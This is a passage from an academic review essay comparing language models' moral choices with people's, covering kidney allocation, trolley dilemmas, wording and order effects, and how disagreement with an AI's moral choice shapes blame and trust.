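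Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a terrible exception in an emergency but object when engineers turn it into a standing rule, or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. The written answers fit the first explanation better, at least for the engineers. Support for diverting was lowest in the engineers' case, yet only 5.6% of participants who judged the engineers complained that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without engineers.

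The experiment does not refute Kneer and Viehoff. Chen and Xie found no difference between human and robot in the kind of dilemma where Kneer and Viehoff expected none. A better test would check whether the difference that does appear in the resource cases disappears when the story mentions the engineers.

The experiment shows that a single detail about a robot's origin can change the standard people apply to it. A robot that diverted the train went against the judgment of 21% of participants when the story left out the engineers, and 32% when it mentioned them. In a study that mentions the engineers, about ten more people in every hundred will therefore count as disagreeing with a robot that diverts the train, and about ten fewer as disagreeing with one that does not.

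## Where language models' moral choices differ from people's

In studies of how people react to a robot at a rail switch, the researchers choose what the robot does. How often people will disagree with real AI systems on moral questions depends on what those systems choose. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the easiest to check, because researchers can give a model a dilemma that people have already answered and compare the answers.

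A language model's moral choices can differ from people's in more than one way. Suppose most people would give a donated kidney to the younger of two patients, though many hesitate. One model gives it to the older patient because the younger one drinks heavily. A second gives it to the younger patient every time, without hesitation. A third gives it to whichever patient the question mentions first. Only the first model clearly disagrees with most people in the sense used here, since it chooses the other patient because it ranks the norms differently. The second agrees with the majority. It may look overconfident to people who are torn, but it doesn't contradict their choice, because they favour neither option. The third will contradict some users, but its choice reflects no ranking of norms, and swapping the order of the patients would turn the disagreement into agreement.

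### Choosing between two kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with people who had faced the same choices in three earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, but all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the findings may not hold for their successors.

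In the first experiment, each case described two patients by age (18, 32, 55 or 90), drinks per day before diagnosis (0 to 2) and number of dependents (0 to 2). Nine of the 14 cases varied a single attribute, and five set attributes against each other. Each model answered the set 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models matched people's choices less well on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from the human majority once age and drinking differed too.

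A second experiment tested which attributes matter most. It combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission) into eight patients, and 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs. The models and the people agreed on the top two and bottom two patients. Among the other four, people generally put age first and would give the kidney to a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker in the same health, while many models would give it to the old light drinker.

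Some models also based their choices on a single attribute. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health, and the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. This resembles alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. People usually favoured the younger patient too, but could choose the older one when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

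The third experiment used cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, along with some easy ones for comparison. Where over 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. In several of the divisive cases, most models chose a different patient from the one most people chose. For people, having dependent children or drinking little could make up for a record of serious crimes, but for the models it often did not. The models also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting and to obesity.

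These are probably the best-documented cases of models putting a different norm first, though not all of them are purely moral. The profiles list drinking habits but no prognosis, so a model that always chooses the lighter drinker may be penalising a vice or reflecting medical text in which heavy drinkers do badly after surgery. The result for dependents is more clearly moral, because having children has little to do with how well the kidney will work. Anyone who thinks a patient's children should count has a moral disagreement with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

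### Different priorities in other dilemmas

Models from the same company can give opposing advice on moral dilemmas. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models for advice on the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, 1,000 times each.

| Answer | GPT-4o, trolley | o1-mini, trolley | GPT-4o, footbridge | o1-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, sacrifice one | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
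| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| Evades the question | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refuses to answer | 1.8% or less | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

On the trolley problem, o1-mini had a firm priority, while GPT-4o gave both answers to the same question. Whether a user disagreed with GPT-4o therefore depended partly on chance.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against killing. They asked each question in three equivalent forms and in both orders to average out some of the effects of wording. Nineteen of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule, and most companies' newer models leaned further that way. They then surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and sorted each dilemma by whether people mostly kept the rule, mostly broke it or were split.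 Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's category in 50% of these dilemmas, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama 3.1 70B in 45%, and each of these was its company's closest match.

Those percentages overstate moral disagreement. When people are split on whether to follow a rule, a model that firmly follows it counts as a mismatch, even though its choice matches that of about half the people. The categories are also rough. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions of each dilemma, only about 33 answered each version, and with a sample that small, a dilemma can easily end up in the wrong category.

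The other three versions of a dilemma each changed a detail that might matter morally. For example, someone who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Making the person in need a relative or friend moved people 12.2 percentage points towards breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly moved them 10.5 points, and spelling out the good consequences moved them 8.3. Most models, though not Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved furthest when the consequences were spelled out. The survey was small and the human figures are close together, so their order is uncertain, but they suggest that a person and a model may agree about a bare dilemma and disagree when the person in need is a relative or friend.

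Newer models do not seem to have fully closed the gap. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares models' decisions on 100 dilemmas with human votes. Gemini 3 Flash Preview matched one of the votes in 80% of the dilemmas, and the older GPT-4o matched the same vote in 78%. We would need to know how often two people differ on these dilemmas to judge whether that is a lot of disagreement.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue against the view that such differences arise because models overlook considerations that people notice. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and compared the lists with those of professional philosophers. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. The test is not very demanding, since the tiny Llama 3.2 3B scored 81.2%. Still, the results suggest that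 models are more likely to weigh considerations differently from people than to miss them, at least when asked for a complete list.

### More certainty than people show

In the 14 kidney cases, people went against the majority choice 17.31% of the time. Among the eight models for which Dickerson and colleagues give a figure, the rate ran from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The human rate measures disagreement among people, each of whom may be quite sure, while the model rate measures how often a single model changes its answer. A single person asked 60 times might be just as repetitive, so the lower rates don't show that models are more certain than people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a model's spread of answers is what matters, because in practice one model answers everybody. That is a fair point about whether minority views get heard, but it isn't evidence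 that the model is more certain than any one person.

A model that always gives the majority's answer disagrees with fewer people than another human would. If 17% of people dissent in some case, the model disagrees with 17% of those who ask, while two people picked at random would disagree about 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). The drawback is that the model disagrees with the same minority every time.

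The option of flipping a coin gives better evidence about hesitation. When offered it, people used it across most of the cases, while the models almost never did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose these options either, though the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

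Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggested to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, that people may be indecisive because "they don't want to accept agency". Someone who flips a coin for that reason may still know which patient they favour, so even here the gap between people and language models may not be one of moral certainty.

Training on people's decisions can make a model choose a coin flip more often, but often in different cases than people do. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. None of the models chose the coin flip before training. Afterwards they chose it regularly, but over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they didn't flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had.

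The same overconfidence appears in everyday conflicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, it compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The two shares were close where commenters agreed. Where commenters were almost evenly split, the shares for the OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) differed from the commenters' by about 34 percentage points on average. A gap of that size from an even split means that the model gives one answer about 84% of the time. The favoured answer was usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

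The models' reasons were narrower too. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten were the same on both lists, so the models mostly mentioned the values that people mention most and seldom mentioned others. This need not conflict with Zhu and Lazar's result, because a model that can list many considerations on request may still use only a few when it gives a verdict.

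### When a small change of wording matters

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respond to the meaning of a moral scenario or just its wording. The researchers took 30 short descriptions of behaviour and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, in ways that changed the meaning a good deal. In one, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave both versions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments.

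The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original items, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded items. People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. For example, people rated campaigning for the release of prisoners at 2.60 when the prisoners were wrongfully convicted and −1.35 when they were rightfully convicted, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81.

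The original items were an easy test, which makes the high starting correlation less impressive. People rated every original item as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.96 and 2.40. A model could have reached a correlation of about 0.99 just by sorting the items into two groups and giving every item in a group the same score. The reworded items were a harder test because more of them fell in the middle of the scale.

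Few of the 30 items involve a norm conflict, and the models' failures look more like misreading than like different values. GPT-4o-mini, for example, presumably does not favor the rightfully convicted. In a conversation, though, a user would see only a verdict they reject and could easily mistake a misreading for a moral disagreement. All four models are now old, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether current ones make the same mistakes.

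### Inaction, "no" and the order of the options

The models in that experiment responded too little to changes in meaning, while models in other studies change their answers even when the meaning stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices.

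Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found two other systematic patterns in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models endorsed inaction more often than the 285 people who answered the same dilemmas and, unlike those people, tended to answer "no" even when rephrasing the question reversed the meaning of "no" (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Both biases appeared in the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training or in Centaur, so the training meant to make chatbots behave well may be the cause.

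A model that prefers inaction, like a person who leaves the switch alone, may be following a norm or may just be reluctant to intervene. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to isolate this reluctance with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering by killing it. The first question is whether the driver should tell the friend to do so. The second is whether the driver should stop the friend, who is already about to kill the deer. A model that gives priority to ending the deer's suffering should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Answering no to both would let the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, which suggests a reluctance to intervene.

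| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to bring out the bias, so these rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce. They also had no human participants for comparison. GPT-4o's low rate is hard to reconcile with the strong bias that Cheung and colleagues report, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the dilemmas and the method.

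The tendency toward inaction was easy to shift. Across the eight models in the main test, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of double inaction from 30.0% to 14.0%, but raised double action from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking the models to imagine the reversed situation before answering raised double inaction to 56.7%. A tendency that changes this much with one extra instruction is at most a weak norm, so a person who objects to such a model's inaction is probably not disagreeing with a rival moral view.

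### Is there a stable priority underneath?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices fit any ranking of moral principles. They showed GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 pairs of wrongs, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. If a model ranks the principles, and it treats wrong A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should also treat A as worse than C. Only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking even loosely. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders in three of its six comparisons.

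When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models suddenly had a tidy ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people have it. Averaging can create a preference that the model does not consistently show. A model that calls the injury worse 90% of the time when it comes first, and 30% of the time when it comes second, calls it worse 60% of the time on average. That looks like a mild preference, although the answer flips with the order. The same thing could produce apparent agreement or disagreement with people in any study that reports only averages. (Dickerson and colleagues did rerun their kidney cases with the patients' positions swapped.)

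Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reached a more favourable result with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The study put 20 dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials. To measure a model's view without a yes-or-no question, Huang had it rate the acceptability of each of the two options, using several scales and wordings, and subtracted one rating from the other. The difference can range from −1 to +1, and it typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent wordings. Gemini 3 Flash consistently departed from the other models' usual ordering of the dilemmas, as would be expected if its priorities really differed.

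Yes-or-no answers from the same models could be very misleading. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an option when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word and 21 to its position on the page. This estimate rests on fewer complete sets of answers than planned. Reasoning removed most of the effect. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly free of the problem on this test, at 8 points, but it strongly favoured whichever answer affirmed the statement in the question, even when the answers were labelled A and B. This tendency measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested. All of these effects were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

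Wasson and colleagues read each answer from the model's first word, with reasoning turned off, so part of the instability they found may come from the same source. The two results are also compatible, because a model may have a settled view of each dilemma without a general ranking of principles behind those views. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that people's stated principles also match their own verdicts only partly.

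Huang also had the models answer in their own words and used other models to classify the decisions. In 97.5% of more than 23,000 answers, the model clearly chose one option, and its choices matched its ratings well (median correlation 0.87). People who ask a chatbot about a dilemma usually get a free-text answer like these rather than a bare "yes" or "no". When one of these newer models disagrees with them, the disagreement is therefore more likely to reflect a stable view of the case than a quirk of the question.

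## From rejecting a choice to judging the agent: blame, trust and moral competence

A person who learns that a chatbot would give a kidney to the older of two patients has learned how it answers one question. Trust concerns what the chatbot will do in other cases, so to distrust it, the person has to treat the choice as a sign of something lasting, such as what the chatbot values or how well it can weigh competing considerations. Researchers rarely observe this step. In most experiments, they show participants a choice and then collect ratings, so they have to infer the reasoning in between from which ratings fall and by how much.

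### From a broken norm to blame

Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, describe the path to blame as a sequence that begins when an observer notices a bad event and asks whether an agent caused it by violating a norm. If so, the observer works out what the agent knew, wanted and intended, and judges from this how wrong the act was and how much blame the agent deserves. The observer then decides whether the grounds are good enough to criticise the agent openly. Criticism may lead the agent to change its behaviour. If it doesn't, the observer may criticise again, complain to others or withdraw.

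Suppose the robot in the mine leaves the train on its track, and the person watching would have diverted it. Four miners die, and the watcher thinks the robot should have saved them. The robot saw the danger and could have used the switch, so its inaction was deliberate. How much the watcher blames it then depends on its reason. A robot that followed a rule against killing will probably get less blame than one that wanted to protect the company's equipment. Another watcher, who would also have left the switch alone, may decide that the robot violated no norm and never consider its reason. Disagreement therefore starts the sequence of judgments that leads to blame, but the amount of blame depends on what the person concludes later.

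People may answer the question about reasons differently when the agent is a machine. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites research in which people described an AI's wrongdoing in terms of how the system functions, not what it wanted, and shifted the blame to its designers. Two studies published in 2022 compared violations of several kinds of norm by humans and artificial agents. Participants more often saw nothing wrong in the artificial agents' actions and blamed those agents less.

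But low blame does not imply trust. Someone who thinks the robot was only running its program may blame the engineers and still distrust the robot, since the program will run the same way next time. In two online experiments by Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024), participants on average both blamed and trusted humans more than artificial agents.

The sequence also includes social correction, which most experiments leave out. Voiklis and Malle argue that communities keep blame in check because people challenge hasty accusations and the accused can answer back. In one of the studies they describe, participants objected to harsh criticism of mild offences but were more tolerant of overly gentle criticism. Participants who read about a robot and rate its blame on a slider face no such challenge, so their scores may be harsher than the blame they would defend in conversation. Voiklis and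 Malle acknowledge that few experiments had examined how the steps in the sequence affect one another, so the sequence is better treated as a plausible model than as an established mechanism.

### What the person may conclude about the agent

People can blame a friend for a broken promise without deciding that the friend is dishonest. Similarly, someone who rejects the robot's decision could draw any of three conclusions about it. The robot may have bad values and so have given the four lives little weight. It may be poor at recognising or weighing what was at stake. Or it may have understood both norms and ranked them defensibly, but differently from the person.

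Each conclusion should affect moral trust, which is about honesty and good principles, differently from capacity trust, which is about skill and reliability.

| Conclusion about the agent | Moral trust | Capacity trust | Perceived moral competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad values | falls sharply | mostly holds | falls, because the agent knows the norms but does not act on them |
| Poor ability | mostly holds | falls sharply | falls, because the agent cannot recognise or weigh the norms |
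| Defensible priority | mostly holds | mostly holds | mostly holds |

A person who rejects an agent's choice may not want it at the switch, even if its priority is defensible, because they will expect it to decide the same way in similar cases. This could appear as lower capacity trust on the mine study's trust questionnaire, since one of its reliability items is "someone you can count on".

People may instead form one overall impression of the agent and let it influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Both kinds of trust would then fall together whatever the person had concluded, and researchers could learn little from the ratings about why trust fell.

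### The same harm for different reasons

The military task designed by Kox and colleagues shows most clearly how people form these conclusions, because each participant experienced the same harm twice and heard a different reason for it each time. The participants were 44 students, most of them Dutch. In both missions, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of them. The partner later attributed this to a weak sensor in one mission and to the need for speed in the other. Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points.

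| Average rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before hearing any explanation, participants lowered their rating of the partner's ability the most, as if they assumed it had made a mistake. When the partner admitted a mistake, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting levels, but its ability rating stayed a point lower. When the partner said it had chosen speed, its benevolence rating fell by a further half point. Results did not differ reliably between human and robot partners.

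Kox and colleagues did not measure which route participants would have chosen themselves. The instructions asked them to search the area both thoroughly and quickly, so some may have agreed with the partner's priority. Participants were also the ones in danger, and resentment at someone who risks your safety without asking is different from disagreement about how to treat strangers, and may be stronger.

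For comparison, Frazier, McCurry and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, tested violations that hardly anyone would defend. Each of the 122 participants in the analysis watched a short video of a robot. In some videos, the robot either joined the end of a queue or cut in. In others, it entered a lift and either kept its distance from the other passenger or crowded them. On a scale from 0 to 7, moral trust was 3.25 for the rude robot and 5.07 for the polite one. Performance trust, which is much the same as capacity trust, was 4.61 for the rude robot and 5.71 for the polite one.

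Moral trust fell by more points than performance trust, as expected if people concluded that the robot had bad values. But ratings of moral trust also varied more between participants, so the two drops were almost equal when measured in standard deviations (about 0.9 for moral trust and 0.8 for performance trust). Participants also thought the rude robot was less aware of what it was doing (4.88 against 5.83 out of 7), so some of them may have attributed its rudeness to poor ability. Even a plain violation therefore distinguished the two kinds of trust much less clearly than the three conclusions would predict.

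### Advisers who recommend what the person rejects

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with a total of 2,604 participants, all living in the United Kingdom. In the first two studies, they recorded participants' own views before showing them any advice.

In Study 1, 1,008 people read a dilemma about whether to harm someone to save others, and rated on a seven-point scale what the person in the story should do. They then read a recommendation from a human expert or an AI. A utilitarian adviser recommended the sacrifice and appealed to the greater good. A non-utilitarian adviser rejected it, saying that killing people is simply wrong. Participants rated how trustworthy the adviser was from 1 to 7, then repeated the task with another dilemma and another adviser, who gave the opposite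 recommendation. In some dilemmas the harm was a means to saving others, as in smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. In others it was a side effect, as in diverting poisonous gas away from several people and into a room with one.

Which advice came first was decided at random, so some people with the same view of the crying baby heard opposite advice. Study 2 used the same method with 1,030 people, but replaced the side-effect cases with dilemmas about helping. In one, an engineer must choose between spending a week building homes for a charity and keeping her mother company after an operation. The utilitarian adviser recommended the charity.

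In both studies, agreement with the advice predicted trust much better than whether the adviser was human. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in trust each factor accounts for, after setting aside what the other factors explain. (These percentages follow from the published test statistics.)

| Dilemmas | Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | Variation due to agreement | Variation due to human or AI adviser |
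|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, harm as a side effect | 70.3% | 17% | 5% |
| Study 1, harm as a means | 42.3% | 24% | 1% |
| Study 2, harm as a means | 45.0% | 28% | 4% |
| Study 2, helping strangers or those close | 21.9% | 18% | 4% |

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when both gave the same advice. But the effect of agreement on trust did not differ reliably between human and AI advisers in any of the four sets of dilemmas, so disagreement seems to reduce trust in both by about the same amount.

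#### Some recommendations cost more than others

Overall, participants in Study 2 trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma. When Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the adviser, the difference disappeared in the dilemmas about helping. People distrusted the adviser who would send the engineer to the charity because most of them disagreed with it. In the dilemmas about harm, participants still trusted the utilitarian adviser somewhat less than agreement alone would predict, especially if it was human. Earlier research on human agents suggests this is because people often see a willingness to sacrifice someone as a sign that a person will be a less committed and less predictable partner.

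This remaining penalty is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of agreement. For the dilemmas about helping, the published table gives a test statistic of 74.49 and a p-value of 0.861 for the type of advice. These cannot come from the same test, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the exact numbers for this effect.

Disagreement also appears to have reduced trust in utilitarian advisers more than in non-utilitarian ones in the dilemmas about harm. Perhaps people who would smother the baby can respect an adviser who refuses, because refusing to kill seems a defensible priority, while people who would refuse see a recommendation to kill more as a sign of bad values. Alternatively, people who accept the sacrifice may trust advisers more in general, which would produce the same pattern.

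In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on "whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning the AI uses". That may be true, but these studies cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the recommendation, because every adviser who recommended a sacrifice appealed to the greater good and every adviser who rejected one appealed to a duty.

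#### What people expect after they agree

Myers and Everett also asked participants whether they expected to agree with the adviser on a different moral problem. They report that the more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree in future, but the more they agreed with an AI adviser, the less they expected to agree with it again. They conclude that people are more likely to regard good advice from an AI as a fluke.

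The difference between human and AI advisers was modest in Study 1 (p = 0.031) and clearer in Study 2 (p < 0.001). The tests compare the two relationships, so they show that agreement reassures people less when the adviser is an AI, but not that it makes them more pessimistic. This still matters for designers, because an AI that gives people the answer they favour gains about as much trust as a human would, but less confidence about the next question.

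This may be partly because people expect an AI to be utilitarian. In Study 2, non-utilitarian advice surprised participants more when it came from an AI than from a human. Someone who rejects the sacrifice may therefore expect an AI that also rejects it to make utilitarian choices later.

#### Consistency can make up for disagreement

Factors other than agreement also mattered. In Study 3a, 189 people compared three advisers who each answered three versions of the crying-baby dilemma. In the original, a parent could save five people by smothering the baby with a hand. One variant replaced the hand with a pillow, and the other raised the number of people saved to a hundred. One adviser rejected the sacrifice in all three versions, another accepted it only when it would save a hundred people, and the third accepted it only when the parent used a pillow.

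Participants trusted the adviser who never changed its answer more than the one who responded to the number of lives, although on average they agreed with the two equally. They least trusted the adviser swayed by the pillow. Myers and Everett had predicted that people would most trust the adviser who responded to the number of lives.

Study 3b repeated the comparison with 377 people and a new story, in which a man must kill a colleague at random to stop a bomb. It added an adviser who always recommended the killing. Participants trusted this adviser about as much as the one who responded to numbers, even though they agreed with it less. They again trusted the adviser who always refused the most, and the one who changed its answer for an irrelevant reason (here, because a woman had to do the killing) the least.

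An adviser whose answer depends on a pillow seems unable to tell what matters, and people apparently count that against it more than a firm view they reject. The preference for the adviser who never changed is harder to interpret, because Malle and Scheutz treat adjusting norms to the context as a sign of moral competence. Participants may have thought the adviser who adjusted was less competent, or competent but harder to predict. Myers and Everett measured trust with one question, "How trustworthy do you think [advisor] is?", so we cannot tell which from their data. Participants in Study 3 also gave their own views only after seeing the advice and rating the advisers, which makes the measure of agreement less reliable than in the first two studies.

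In Studies 1 and 2, participants said how much they would blame a person who followed the advice, and they blamed people more for following an AI than for following a human. This is little evidence of how much they would blame the adviser, but it suggests that people who rely on an AI in a moral dilemma are judged more harshly by others.

### Unpopular advice in the mine

Starr and colleagues did measure the two kinds of trust separately, for the robot or human assistant who advises the repairman in the mine.

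| Average trust, 0 to 7 | Advice to switch | Advice not to switch | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | 4.41 | 3.80 | 4.55 | 3.66 |
| Capacity trust | 4.91 | 4.03 | 4.43 | 4.51 |

The robot received less moral trust than the human whatever it advised. Capacity trust was similar for both overall, but it depended on the advice. The robot's capacity score fell 1.29 points, from 5.15 when it advised switching to 3.86 when it did not. The human's score fell 0.47 points, from 4.66 to 4.19. Starr and colleagues suggest that people expect robots to follow moral norms more reliably than humans do. If so, people may see a robot that gives the unexpected answer as faulty, but see a human who gives the same answer as someone facing a terrible decision.

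Capacity trust fell by 0.88 points (about 0.67 standard deviations) between the two kinds of advice, and moral trust fell by 0.61 points (about 0.42 standard deviations). The rude robots in Frazier's videos instead lost slightly more moral trust than performance trust. The larger drop in capacity trust here is closer to what we would expect if people saw unwelcome moral advice as a sign of poor ability. But the two experiments used different stories and different versions of the questionnaire, so the comparison is only suggestive.

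All these averages compare the options, not people who agreed with the choice and people who disagreed, but we can roughly guess the effect of disagreement. In Chen and Xie's survey, 78.7% of those who judged a robot thought it should divert the train. If the same share held here, and if the difference between the options came entirely from disagreement, the difference between the averages would be only 57% of the effect of disagreement (2 × 0.787 − 1). Disagreement would then lower moral trust by about 1.1 points and capacity trust by about 1.5.

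Either assumption could be wrong. In particular, an adviser who proposes a way to save four people may look more capable even to someone who thinks the repairman should not use it.

Blame followed a different pattern from trust. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave human advisers almost the same blame for recommending the switch (3.30) as for advising against it (3.39), yet trusted them less when they advised against it. Robots received 4.16 and 5.26, but the evidence for a real difference between those two ratings was inconclusive. People can therefore trust an adviser less without blaming them more, perhaps because they excuse the advice but would rather not rely on it again.

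Armbruster and colleagues did ask participants whether they agreed with the agent's choice. In two experiments, participants judged actions and failures to act by human and artificial agents. One experiment used life-or-death dilemmas (491 people), and the other used dilemmas with serious but not fatal consequences (490 people). For both human and artificial agents, the best predictor of blame and trust was whether participants agreed with the agent's choice and considered it morally appropriate. For artificial agents, negative attitudes towards robots also predicted blame and trust.

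On average, Armbruster and colleagues found more trust in agents that did not act, the opposite of the result in the mine story. These findings are easier to reconcile if trust depends mainly on agreement, because the option most people favor varies between stories. However, these experiments measured agreement by asking participants to judge the choice the agent had made, rather than asking for their own view in advance. Someone who distrusts robots may call a robot's choice inappropriate for that reason, so the distrust would cause the disagreement. Myers and Everett's first two studies avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence that disagreement lowers trust.

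### Does the agent seem less morally competent?

Trust questionnaires do not include questions about whether an agent knows the relevant norms and can weigh them. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) came closer by asking six questions about moral agency, which they define as the capacity to understand moral norms, follow them and take responsibility.

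In their first experiment, with 254 participants, a collision sends a car out of control towards two pedestrians. The driver, or an autonomous driving system, can let the car run them over or swerve and kill one pedestrian instead. Participants attributed more moral agency to both the driver and the system when they swerved. In the second experiment, with 269 participants, swerving takes the car over a cliff and kills the driver.

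| Average perceived moral agency, 1 to 5 | Kills the two pedestrians | Sacrifices the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| Human driver | 2.68 | 4.34 |

The sacrifice raises ratings of the human driver much more than ratings of the system, probably because the human gives up his own life while the system gives up someone else's. The half-point difference for the system is more relevant here. An AI that makes the less popular choice seems to have a weaker grasp of morality, even though it drives just as well and faces the same facts.

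Dong and colleagues asked participants about permissibility before and after revealing what happened, but not which option they would choose. The permissibility questions concerned the decision-maker, and the earlier answers mostly reflected a preference for human drivers. The half-point difference therefore compares two options, as the averages from the mine do. Their definition of moral agency also includes acting in line with moral norms, so someone who thinks the car should have swerved may give a lower rating for that reason alone, while believing that the system understood the situation perfectly well.

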